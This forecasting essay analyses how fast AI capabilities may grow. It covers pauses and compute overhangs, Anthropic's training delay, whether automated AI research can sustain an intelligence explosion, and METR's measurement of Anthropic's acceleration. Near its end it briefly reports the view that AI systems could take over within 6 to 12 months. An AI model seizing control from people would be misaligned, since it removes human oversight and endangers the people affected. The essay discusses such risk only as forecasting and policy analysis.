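Building quickly to use up hardware gradually also helps prevent a jump only if AGI needs more compute than today's largest training runs use. By Our World in Data's estimate, GPT-6 Astra's training compute was 940 times Cotra's lowest biological anchor, which is based on a human childhood. If someone finds an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a child, the overhang is already about that large, and a ninefold increase in compute during a pause would add about a third to it on a logarithmic scale.

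The case for a pause also depends on what people do with the time. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that making each new level of AI safe takes time, even if AI systems do most of the safety research. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, lists overhangs among the possible harms of restraint, because society would have had no chance to adapt to the stored-up progress. He worries more that restraint could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage. Despite these risks, he supports developing the ability to slow down.

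Carlsmith also points out that governments can restrict access to compute more easily than they can stop research on algorithms. If researchers keep improving algorithms during a pause, any compute that escapes the restrictions becomes more useful every year. In the table, a pause in which chips and algorithms both keep improving on trend delays nothing and ends in a 144-fold jump. That is the worst result for anyone who wants AI to develop gradually, although the calculation assumes researchers can improve algorithms just as fast without training new models.

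The timing of the pause also matters. If AGI is still 1,000-fold away, a ninefold jump leaves almost two years of ordinary progress for people to study the new models and prepare. If AGI is only ninefold away when the pause begins, the first large training run afterwards could reach it. A late pause might still be worth more than an early one, because researchers could use the time to study systems that are nearly AGI. But it would need a plan for restarting, such as increasing the size of training runs in small steps.

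*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a way to slow AI development without leaving chips idle. AI companies would limit research on new capabilities to 15 percent of their compute and use more for customers and safety research. Independent auditors would check how each company divides its compute. Larsen and Dean estimate that starting the limit in January 2027 would delay self-sustaining acceleration by about a year. They consider that too short and would use the year to agree on something more durable.

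In the proposal's example, a company starts with 64 percent of its compute in capability research, and a limit cuts that share to 15 percent. If the company's total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the 15 percent share provides as much research compute after about 19 months as 64 percent does today. The limit also creates an overhang, because a company that went back to 64 percent could increase its capability research more than fourfold almost immediately. However, customers would keep paying for the chips, so the limit would cost companies less than a complete halt.

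### What Anthropic's six-week delay changes

Anthropic provided a small real example of waiting in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend) and the security protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). According to the passage StanislavKrym quotes, no safety or security incident prompted the delay. Amodei argued for slowing AI development but rejected stopping or pausing it as infeasible and undesirable.

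Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. But a model from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

Both descriptions can be right. Six weeks is a large part of a lead of only a few months, so Anthropic could lose its position because of the delay. But the delay stops only one part of one company's work, since Anthropic's researchers can still run experiments and improve their methods, and other companies can continue training. If algorithmic efficiency grows fourfold a year, a model whose training starts six weeks later can also use methods about 17 percent more efficient.

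A shorter delay can have a larger effect if it applies to every new model. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research, as an experiment. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule as AI takes over more of the research would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has proposed that legislation require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the same two milestones by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively, assuming that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

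In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) reach similar figures for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent evidence. All of these estimates depend on the model's assumption about how much each new AI system speeds up work on the next one.

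## Test whether AI research could speed itself up

How much each AI system speeds up work on the next one affects the length of a delay. If the speedup is large enough, it could also keep AI progress accelerating without more people or chips, because each improvement to AI would improve the workforce that develops it.

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, made this argument in 1965, in a passage that Salvaggio (2026) quotes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

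Cunningham and colleagues point out that this argument is incomplete. Each new machine is a better designer, but its predecessors have already made the easier improvements. If improvements get harder faster than the machines get better at finding them, each generation takes longer than the last.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate when AI research would speed itself up in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their example, one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, two researchers take three months, and if the one after that needs 18, four researchers take 4.5 months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling needs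 only three papers, it takes 1.5 months, and progress speeds up. Progress continues at the same pace if each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

### When the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues write that for acceleration to sustain itself in real AI research, the product of three factors has to be greater than 1.

| Factor | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
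| Return to research | Long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1 percent more research effort | 1 |
| Help from better AI | Rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | about 9 percent |
| Capability from better algorithms | ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows 2.7-fold | 6.5 |

The first factor accounts for diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort have each tripled every year, which gives a factor of 1. The third factor comes from comparing the scores of models trained with different amounts of compute, which implies that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

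If those two values are right, the loop sustains itself once an extra ECI point raises research productivity by about 15 percent (1 ÷ 6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, replacing 4.7 with 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on the second factor, so they make a rough estimate. They assume that AI wasn't yet speeding up engineers in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain, which works out to 9 percent per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). The product of the three factors is then 0.59, so the loop fades.

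At 9 percent a point, doubling algorithmic efficiency increases research effort only about 1.5-fold, but effort would have to double to keep up the pace. If research speed is proportional to effort and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, the second takes 8 months and the third 10.7. At 20 percent a point, each doubling increases effort about 2.5-fold, so the second takes 4.9 months and the third 4.0. After about two years, efficiency has doubled three times at 9 percent a point and seven times at 20 percent.

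A fading loop can still make progress much faster, because people and chips keep coming in from outside. With a product of 0.6, each 1 percent gain in efficiency leads to a further 0.6 percent, then 0.36 percent, and so on, eventually totaling 2.5 percent. With a product of 0.8, the total is 5 percent. AI progress should therefore speed up well before the loop can sustain itself, so a speed-up wouldn't prove that it can.

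The 9 percent is probably too high as an average, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate and because labour is only part of research effort. But the current value may be higher than the average. They argue that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If AI made researchers 1.3 times as productive over the first eight points and four times as productive by the end of the next eight, the gain per point rose from 3 percent to 15 percent. OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests researchers find them far more useful than before.

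That growth also complicates the first factor. If AI agents now make research effort grow fivefold a year, and efficiency still triples, the return to research falls to 0.68 and the threshold rises to 23 percent.

A faster rate of algorithmic progress would lower the threshold, but the assumed rate also has to fit the observed rise in ECI scores. Anson Ho's figure of a tenfold yearly gain would raise the return to research to 2.1 and the product to 1.2, so the loop would already be self-sustaining. But better algorithms alone would then add 15 ECI points a year, and the best score has risen by only 14 a year. Threefold yearly growth in both efficiency and training compute gives 14.3 points, which fits much better.

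In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Why estimates of research returns don't settle it

Most other evidence is about the first factor. Eth and Davidson collected estimates of how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, the estimates range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson thought the figure for AI might be 1 to 4 after adding gains that these estimates miss, such as better post-training. They then lowered it to 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had more and more hardware to work with.

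*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill) gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the 90 percent intervals, two of which include values below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting authors on published papers, which can bias the result in either direction.

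Comparing these figures directly with the threshold of 1, as is often done, is valid only if AI already does all the research. In that case, a 1 percent improvement in software is worth 1 percent more researchers, so the other two factors multiply to 1. On Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures, those factors currently multiply to 0.59. Multiplying 0.59 by returns of 1.2 to 1.9 gives a loop strength of 0.7 to 1.1, a range that includes the threshold. This range is approximate because Ho and Whitfill count only human labour, while Cunningham and colleagues count all research effort.

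A return above 1 also doesn't determine how quickly progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if AI did all the research and returns stayed at Ho and Whitfill's average, each doubling of software quality would take 76 percent as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. But the calculation uses a λ of 1.4 in Jones's research equation, which means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the flow of ideas. If λ were 0.5 and the return stayed the same, progress would take about 3.7 years to become ten times faster.

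Automation would also add a lot of labour at the start, whether or not the loop then grew. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and that AI uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher up to eight hours. At that rate, AI could do the work of 20 million researchers, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power than today's models. Eth and Davidson warn that the first such systems might have to think for far longer. If they needed 1,000 times as many tokens, the same chips could do the work of only 20,000 researchers.

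Even after that, a fading loop could improve software a lot. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, the return to research is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in 300 days. The same improvement would take about two and a half years at the worked forecast's rate of fourfold a year.

### What could slow the loop

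Experiments need compute, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates leave open whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of it. Smaller experiments might help, since OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Researchers could also concentrate on work that needs less compute, such as better prompts and tools for existing models. But past researchers may have found easy discoveries because they were the first to work at each new scale. If so, there would be no more of these discoveries once hardware stopped growing, and the return to research would be lower than the historical estimates.

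AI companies can also use what they earn from better AI to buy more compute. Cunningham and colleagues include this in a larger version of their condition but don't calibrate it. If each ECI point let a company spend 5 percent more on compute, the extra training compute would add 0.33 to the strength of the loop (0.05 × 6.5). If compute accounts for half of research effort, extra experiments and agents would add another 0.16. Together with the original 0.59, the total would be slightly above 1. This loop would be slower than one on fixed hardware because chips and data centres take time to build.

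Training also takes time, however quickly AI researchers think. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord shows that progress can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the time needed for each round of improvement rapidly approaches zero. If every round takes three months and the successive gains are 2-, 4-, 8- and 16-fold, AI improves 1,024-fold in a year. This growth is faster than exponential but still finite.

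Companies could shorten training as their methods improve. With a 30-fold gain in efficiency, a developer could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still use ten times as much effective compute. Post-training can also improve an existing model without a new pretraining run. Nobody knows how far either approach can go, so the time between model generations is worth tracking along with the models' scores.

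Tasks that AI can't do would also limit how much it could speed up research. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. If that work now took people no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. If the share were 95 percent, research would be 20 times as fast, so automating the last few tasks would speed up research far more than automating the first few. Chan and colleagues extrapolate that AI will be able to complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028, but long projects may not be the hardest to automate.

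### Growth spurts and narrow gains

AI may speed up only some parts of model development. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Doubling that process's efficiency cuts the total from 100 to 75, a 1.33-fold gain. The next two doublings give gains of 1.2-fold and 1.11-fold. The total can't fall below 50, however efficient the second process becomes.

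Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". It can also end because an algorithm is near its limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's potential speed can at most double in speed. They expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test. Rapidly falling running costs over a few months are therefore weaker evidence of a lasting acceleration than a series of better designs would be.

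AI research could also accelerate without equal gains in general ability, because the feedback loop needs only the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points to a score for AI research, while a score for other work rises by 4.5 points, then 3, then 2, with each gain two-thirds of the last because good training data is scarce. The score for other work would rise by at most 13.5 points in total, about a year's progress at the recent rate, even if AI research accelerated without limit.

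Narrow progress might later become broad. An AI system built to optimise algorithms could discover a way for models to learn new tasks from very few examples, which would reduce the need for data in every field. Faster AI research makes such a discovery more likely but doesn't guarantee it, which matters to a forecaster whose definition of AGI covers nearly all intellectual work.

### The sceptical case and the replies

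In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that the loop needs to be only about 1.7 times as strong (15 ÷ 9). But we get a result close to Naam's if we replace the fourfold staff estimate with Kwa's labour uplift of 2.5 and give labour an exponent of 0.5 in research effort. An extra ECI point then adds about 3 percent to research effort, so the loop would have to be about five times as strong. Naam's range is therefore plausible as an average since early 2025. It may overstate how much stronger the loop needs to be now, because the latest models probably help more per point than earlier ones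 did.

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's other arguments: AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, each gain in capability should speed up research less than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. In September, Naam also saw no sign of acceleration, but METR's November assessment of Anthropic has weakened that argument. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has become more expensive. If they are right, the acceleration depends partly on rising budgets and would slow if investors stopped paying.

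Nathan Lambert argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that using more agents and compute produces more repetition and waste. He expects AI to become central to its own development without causing an intelligence explosion. Anthropic also writes that full self-improvement is "not inevitable", though it has more reason than most to promote the idea.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. As Smith quotes him, persistence and connecting ideas from different areas are useful in both fields, and in both AI can practise on problems whose answers it can check. The comparison is strongest for small experiments. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but showing that a new training method works at the largest scale may take a large share of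 a company's chips. Patel's argument would be much stronger if small tests reliably predicted the results of large ones.

Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he agrees with critics that today's models can't automate ordinary office jobs, because they lack basic learning abilities. His forecast therefore depends on AI research being easier to automate than most other work, and on the resulting progress helping to automate the rest.

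### Abrupt or continuous progress

The argument about self-improvement overlaps with an older one about whether AI will improve in jumps. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky predicted that an AI system would at some point become far more capable than anything else in the world. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* quotes his definition of "fast" as "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". One of his reasons was that chimpanzee and human brains have much in common, but only humans built a technological civilisation, so a modest improvement in design might make an enormous difference to what AI can do.

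The best-known reply is the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that evolution didn't select animals for their ability to build technology, whereas AI developers are trying to build useful systems. Someone will therefore probably build a very valuable AI system before anyone builds a slightly better one that transforms the world. Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. On this view, progress is continuous but can still be extremely fast, and AI has large effects earlier than it would if progress came in one late jump.

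Yudkowsky and Christiano later made predictions that partly tested their views. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance, and Christiano about 8 percent, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, which is modest evidence. A Google DeepMind system had also reached a silver-medal score the year before, so the gold-medal scores weren't a clear jump.

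AI Impacts looked for jumps in the history of nearly 40 technological trends. In results published in 2020, it found ten events that clearly advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. They included the first nuclear weapons, measured by explosive power per kilogram, and the 1987 discovery of a material that superconducts at much higher temperatures. Assuming the trends covered an average of 100 years each, there was about one jump per 400 years of a trend, or less than a 1 percent chance of a jump in any three years. This estimate may be too high, because the researchers picked some trends in which they already suspected a jump.

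This base rate is a good reason to doubt that a single new model will jump from today's capabilities to AGI. It is much weaker evidence against self-sustaining acceleration, which can happen without a jump. At the recent rate, ten years of progress would add 140 ECI points. Gaining them all in one model would be a discontinuity, but if progress became ten times faster, a series of models could gain them in a year with no large step between any two.

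Christiano's views show that expecting continuous progress doesn't mean expecting AGI to be far off. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and calls for a pause.

### How much weight to give self-sustaining acceleration

A trend based on recent models already includes the effects of cheaper chips and of AI's help in developing those models, so a forecaster should add only the acceleration still to come.

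Self-sustaining acceleration can save at most the time between when AI research is automated and when AGI would otherwise arrive. In the worked forecast, AGI is 2.8 years away. If AI can do all AI research after 2.3 years, even infinitely fast progress from then on would save only six months. If a forecaster expects AGI in 15 years but automated AI research in five, acceleration could save up to ten years. Acceleration therefore matters most to people with long forecasts. But if their forecasts are long because they doubt that AI will learn law or management quickly, a narrow acceleration might save little time.

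In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that AI would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. Even if that happens, the feedback loop could fade, so self-sustaining acceleration is less likely than automation. Someone who gives automation a 50 percent chance, and thinks the loop is then equally likely to grow or fade, would give self-sustaining acceleration a 25 percent chance. That is above the 8 and 20 percent that the two groups of forecasters gave in 2025 for a tripling of the pace of progress. AI has taken on much more of the research since then, so 25 percent seems a reasonable starting point.

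As with the lost-variety argument, the forecaster can then move that share of their probability, this time to the early dates acceleration would bring. The new median is the date by which AGI had a one-in-three chance under the trend forecast alone, provided that acceleration would bring AGI before then. If that forecast has about 10 percent on each year around its median, the median moves about 20 months earlier.

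The 25 percent estimate should change as companies publish better measurements. A forecaster should raise it well above 50 percent if several new models in a row each raise research productivity by more than 15 percent per ECI point and the time between generations keeps shrinking. A forecaster should lower it below 10 percent if the gain per point stays near 3 percent while companies run many more agents.

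## Find the cause of an acceleration that has been measured

By late 2026, measurements showed Anthropic's benchmark scores rising about twice as fast as before October 2025, and OpenAI's pretraining loss falling about seven times as fast as before February 2026. If AI labour caused these changes, a forecaster should expect more acceleration as AI improves. But other causes can produce similar curves, and the effects of some soon wear off.

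### How to read a steeper curve

An apparent acceleration can result from how someone fitted the curve. Fitting two straight lines to a set of points can produce a best place to join them even if the points lie on a smooth bend. A slow stretch before the join also exaggerates what follows. If a company usually gains 15 points a year, gains 5 in a bad year and then gains 15 again, its pace has tripled only because it returned to its usual rate. A forecaster should therefore redraw the curve with other models, a different starting date and, if possible, another measure.

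If the bend is still there, each possible cause predicts something else to look for.

| Possible cause | What else should change | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth in training compute | Training runs grow faster than before | The pace drops when that growth slows |
| A new training method | Scores rise most on the tasks it targets | Other companies speed up when they adopt it |
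| Stored-up research or unused compute | A flat stretch comes first | The pace returns to its long-run average |
| AI labour | Researchers test more ideas and algorithms improve faster | The pace holds or rises as AI improves |

An acceleration can have several causes, but a cause has to change before it can change the rate of progress. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, so that growth was already contributing to the slower progress of 2024.

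### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees to it for eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used for data analysis.

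According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It did get their benchmark scores and the dates when most Anthropic employees could start using them. Those dates measure pace better than release dates do. If a company starts holding its models back for three months instead of one, release dates make its progress look slower than it is.

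The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. These assumptions matter because they affect how much each gain counts in the index. On a logistic scale, which such indices commonly use, going from 90 to 99 percent on a benchmark counts for slightly more than going from 50 to 90. Anthropic's models are close to the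 top of many benchmarks, so a few hard tasks can change the slope a lot.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. The earlier figures for Anthropic may be too low, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its own trend better reflects its progress.

To see how the range affects a forecast date, suppose AGI needs 60 more AECI points (an invented figure). At the old pace of 15 points a year, that takes four years. It takes 3.6 years if progress is 1.1 times as fast, 2.9 years at 1.4 times, 2.1 years at 1.9 times and 1.4 years at 2.9 times. Using only the central estimate therefore hides an uncertainty of more than two years.

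METR's overall judgement was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. This judgement also relied on evidence METR could not publish. The team wasn't unanimous, and METR said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old pace.

### How much of it came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace of improvement doubled, an 80 percent share means that the pace would have risen to 1.2 times the old one without AI's contribution, and AI added the other 0.8. AI would have added 0.24 of the old pace if the total had risen to only 1.3 times the old pace, and 1.6 if it had tripled.

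METR's interviews suggest how AI could have this effect. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, but now try far more ideas. Anthropic's engineers were also producing about eight times as much code, though Anthropic says this overstates the gain.

Another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, but it is unlikely to be enough on its own. If Anthropic's research staff had been doubling every year and then tripled in one year, Anthropic would have 1.5 times as many researchers as the old trend predicted. With λ = 0.5 in Jones's research equation, ideas would then arrive only 1.22 times as fast.

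Compute is a more serious rival explanation. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but this does not rule out experimental compute. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half if Anthropic expanded its experimental compute in proportion to its researchers' increased productivity. With Redwood Research's exponents, labour contributes 55 percent of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale if labour and compute increase equally. Multiplying this by METR's 80 percent gives AI a share of 44 percent.

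A forecast should separate the contribution of AI labour from that of extra compute, because better models can increase AI labour within months, while adding chips takes money, electricity and time. One could argue that AI still caused the whole effect, since Anthropic bought the extra compute to keep its faster researchers busy, but the two would still grow at different speeds. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through.

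The larger problem is that outsiders can't examine most of the evidence about causes. METR says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. dprkay quotes one Anthropic researcher whose favoured explanation appears in the published assessment only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

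A forecaster can therefore trust the acceleration more than the 80 percent figure. Anthropic's acceleration also appears in Epoch AI's public index, but the explanation of its cause depends on METR's judgement about withheld data. One METR team member also received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Anthropic's public statements were even less informative. In August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that these models had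 already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### A jump or a lasting change

Some of the acceleration may have come from a single jump. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored so far above earlier models that *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) discusses whether it used more training compute than the trend would predict. Leaked information suggested that it belonged to a new tier of models, larger than the Opus series. If so, progress could return to a slower pace with later models.

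METR's data are evidence against a jump alone, because newer unreleased models stayed on the faster trend. But dprkay redrew the chart with both a jump at Mythos and a change in slope, and this also fitted well, with a slope after the jump about 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier one. At 1.65 times the old pace, the invented 60 points would take 2.4 years instead of 2.1, or about four months longer.

A jump also changes the estimate of when the acceleration began. dprkay prefers the reading that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and had only recently doubled. That would fit AI labour as the cause, since researchers need time to learn to use a better model and a new training run takes months. This reading also means the latest slope depends on very few models.

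### Whether Anthropic was repeating OpenAI's earlier gain

The blogger nostalgebraist argues in a late-2026 post to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 was catch-up with OpenAI. The industry's best ECI score began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. OpenAI's models produced nearly all of that change. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their scores also began rising about twice as fast. Nobody credited coding agents for the first break, so Anthropic might just have been slower to get the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning.

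A catch-up affects a forecast of the first AGI much less than an industry-wide acceleration does. Suppose one company improves by 14 points a year, and another company 10 points behind it speeds up from 8 points a year to 16. Although the second company has doubled its pace, it needs five years to close the gap, and the best score in the industry then rises only one-seventh faster than before. Unlike the second company in this example, Anthropic has already caught up. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 with all developers included fits the catch-up explanation well.

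However, Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before the break, so this explanation requires a delay between introducing the method and using it on a large scale. That is possible, but no one can check unless Anthropic publishes its reinforcement learning compute.

Anthropic's pretraining loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, according to METR's comparison of the two curves. Reinforcement learning happens after pretraining, so it can't improve the base model's loss. At least some of the improvement must have come from something other than reinforcement learning.

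METR accepts that other factors were probably important in late 2025, which is when nostalgebraist thinks the break happened, so their disagreement is about what kept progress fast a year later. Reinforcement learning probably explains a good part of the initial speed-up, but the faster fall in loss makes it a poor explanation for everything since.

Even if nostalgebraist is right, a forecaster shouldn't assume that the pace will fall back, because OpenAI's scores kept rising at the faster rate after 2024. The catch-up explanation mainly weakens the case for expecting another doubling.

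*METR Time Horizons* (2026) found that the length of tasks AI can complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable fraction of compute. A company that raises reinforcement learning from 1 percent of its training compute to 50 percent multiplies the compute for this stage by 50, on top of any growth in its total training compute. After that, the share can at most double.

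Three of Epoch AI's four measures accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning had not focused on those conditions, so the benchmark offers another way to test for its effect. If Anthropic's models have also improved faster on tasks like these, a general improvement in research is a more likely cause than a repeat of OpenAI's gain.

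### What happened to OpenAI's loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He proposed that AI companies use this loss to set common limits on how fast they develop AI. OpenAI measured it by having each model predict the same code from the company's own codebase, which it had kept out of training. Pachocki reports the loss as log-perplexity, the logarithm of the number of equally likely options that would leave the model equally uncertain.

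*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results for 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range for the speedup as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

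Ordinary scaling laws would predict that each tenfold increase in effective compute lowers loss by less than the one before. If each increase removes a fifth of the remaining avoidable loss, and that loss starts at 0.50, the first increase lowers it by 0.10, the second by 0.08 and the third by 0.064. For loss to fall faster, effective compute has to grow much faster than before, or the training data has to become much more like the test.

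AI labour could help with either, but OpenAI was also catching up after a long period of little progress in pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Except for the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period came from post-training and reasoning. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

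gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that delayed research and unused compute explain most of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After solving its pretraining problems, OpenAI could have used ideas its researchers had already found and then trained a series of larger models on chips it already had. About five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for another large run. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat.

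If OpenAI's compute grew threefold a year for two years while its pretraining runs stayed the same size, it could then make a run nine times larger without giving pretraining a bigger share of its compute. If it had also saved up two years of threefold annual gains in pretraining efficiency, the total stored-up gain in effective compute would be about 81-fold. Both assumptions are generous, because OpenAI had been spending compute and researchers' time on other things.

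A more useful comparison is the average rate from late 2022 to late 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.047 a year on METR's fitted lines. If pretraining research progressed steadily but reached the models late, we should expect that rate from now on. It is about twice the old slope but less than a third of the new one.

### Checking the loss against Anthropic's

Anthropic can serve as a comparison because its loss did not go flat before 2026. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. METR thinks OpenAI's flat stretch may explain some of the difference between the two companies, since the same later progress looks like a larger acceleration after a slow period. The companies used different data, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

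Anthropic's curve had no flat stretch but still seems to accelerate, which stored-up research alone would not explain. A common cause, such as AI labour, better data or faster-growing experimental compute, therefore probably contributed at both companies. The extra acceleration at OpenAI is more likely to have come from its own delay. This comparison covers only two companies, and Anthropic's break is unclear, so it supports a split between the causes but doesn't measure how much each contributed.

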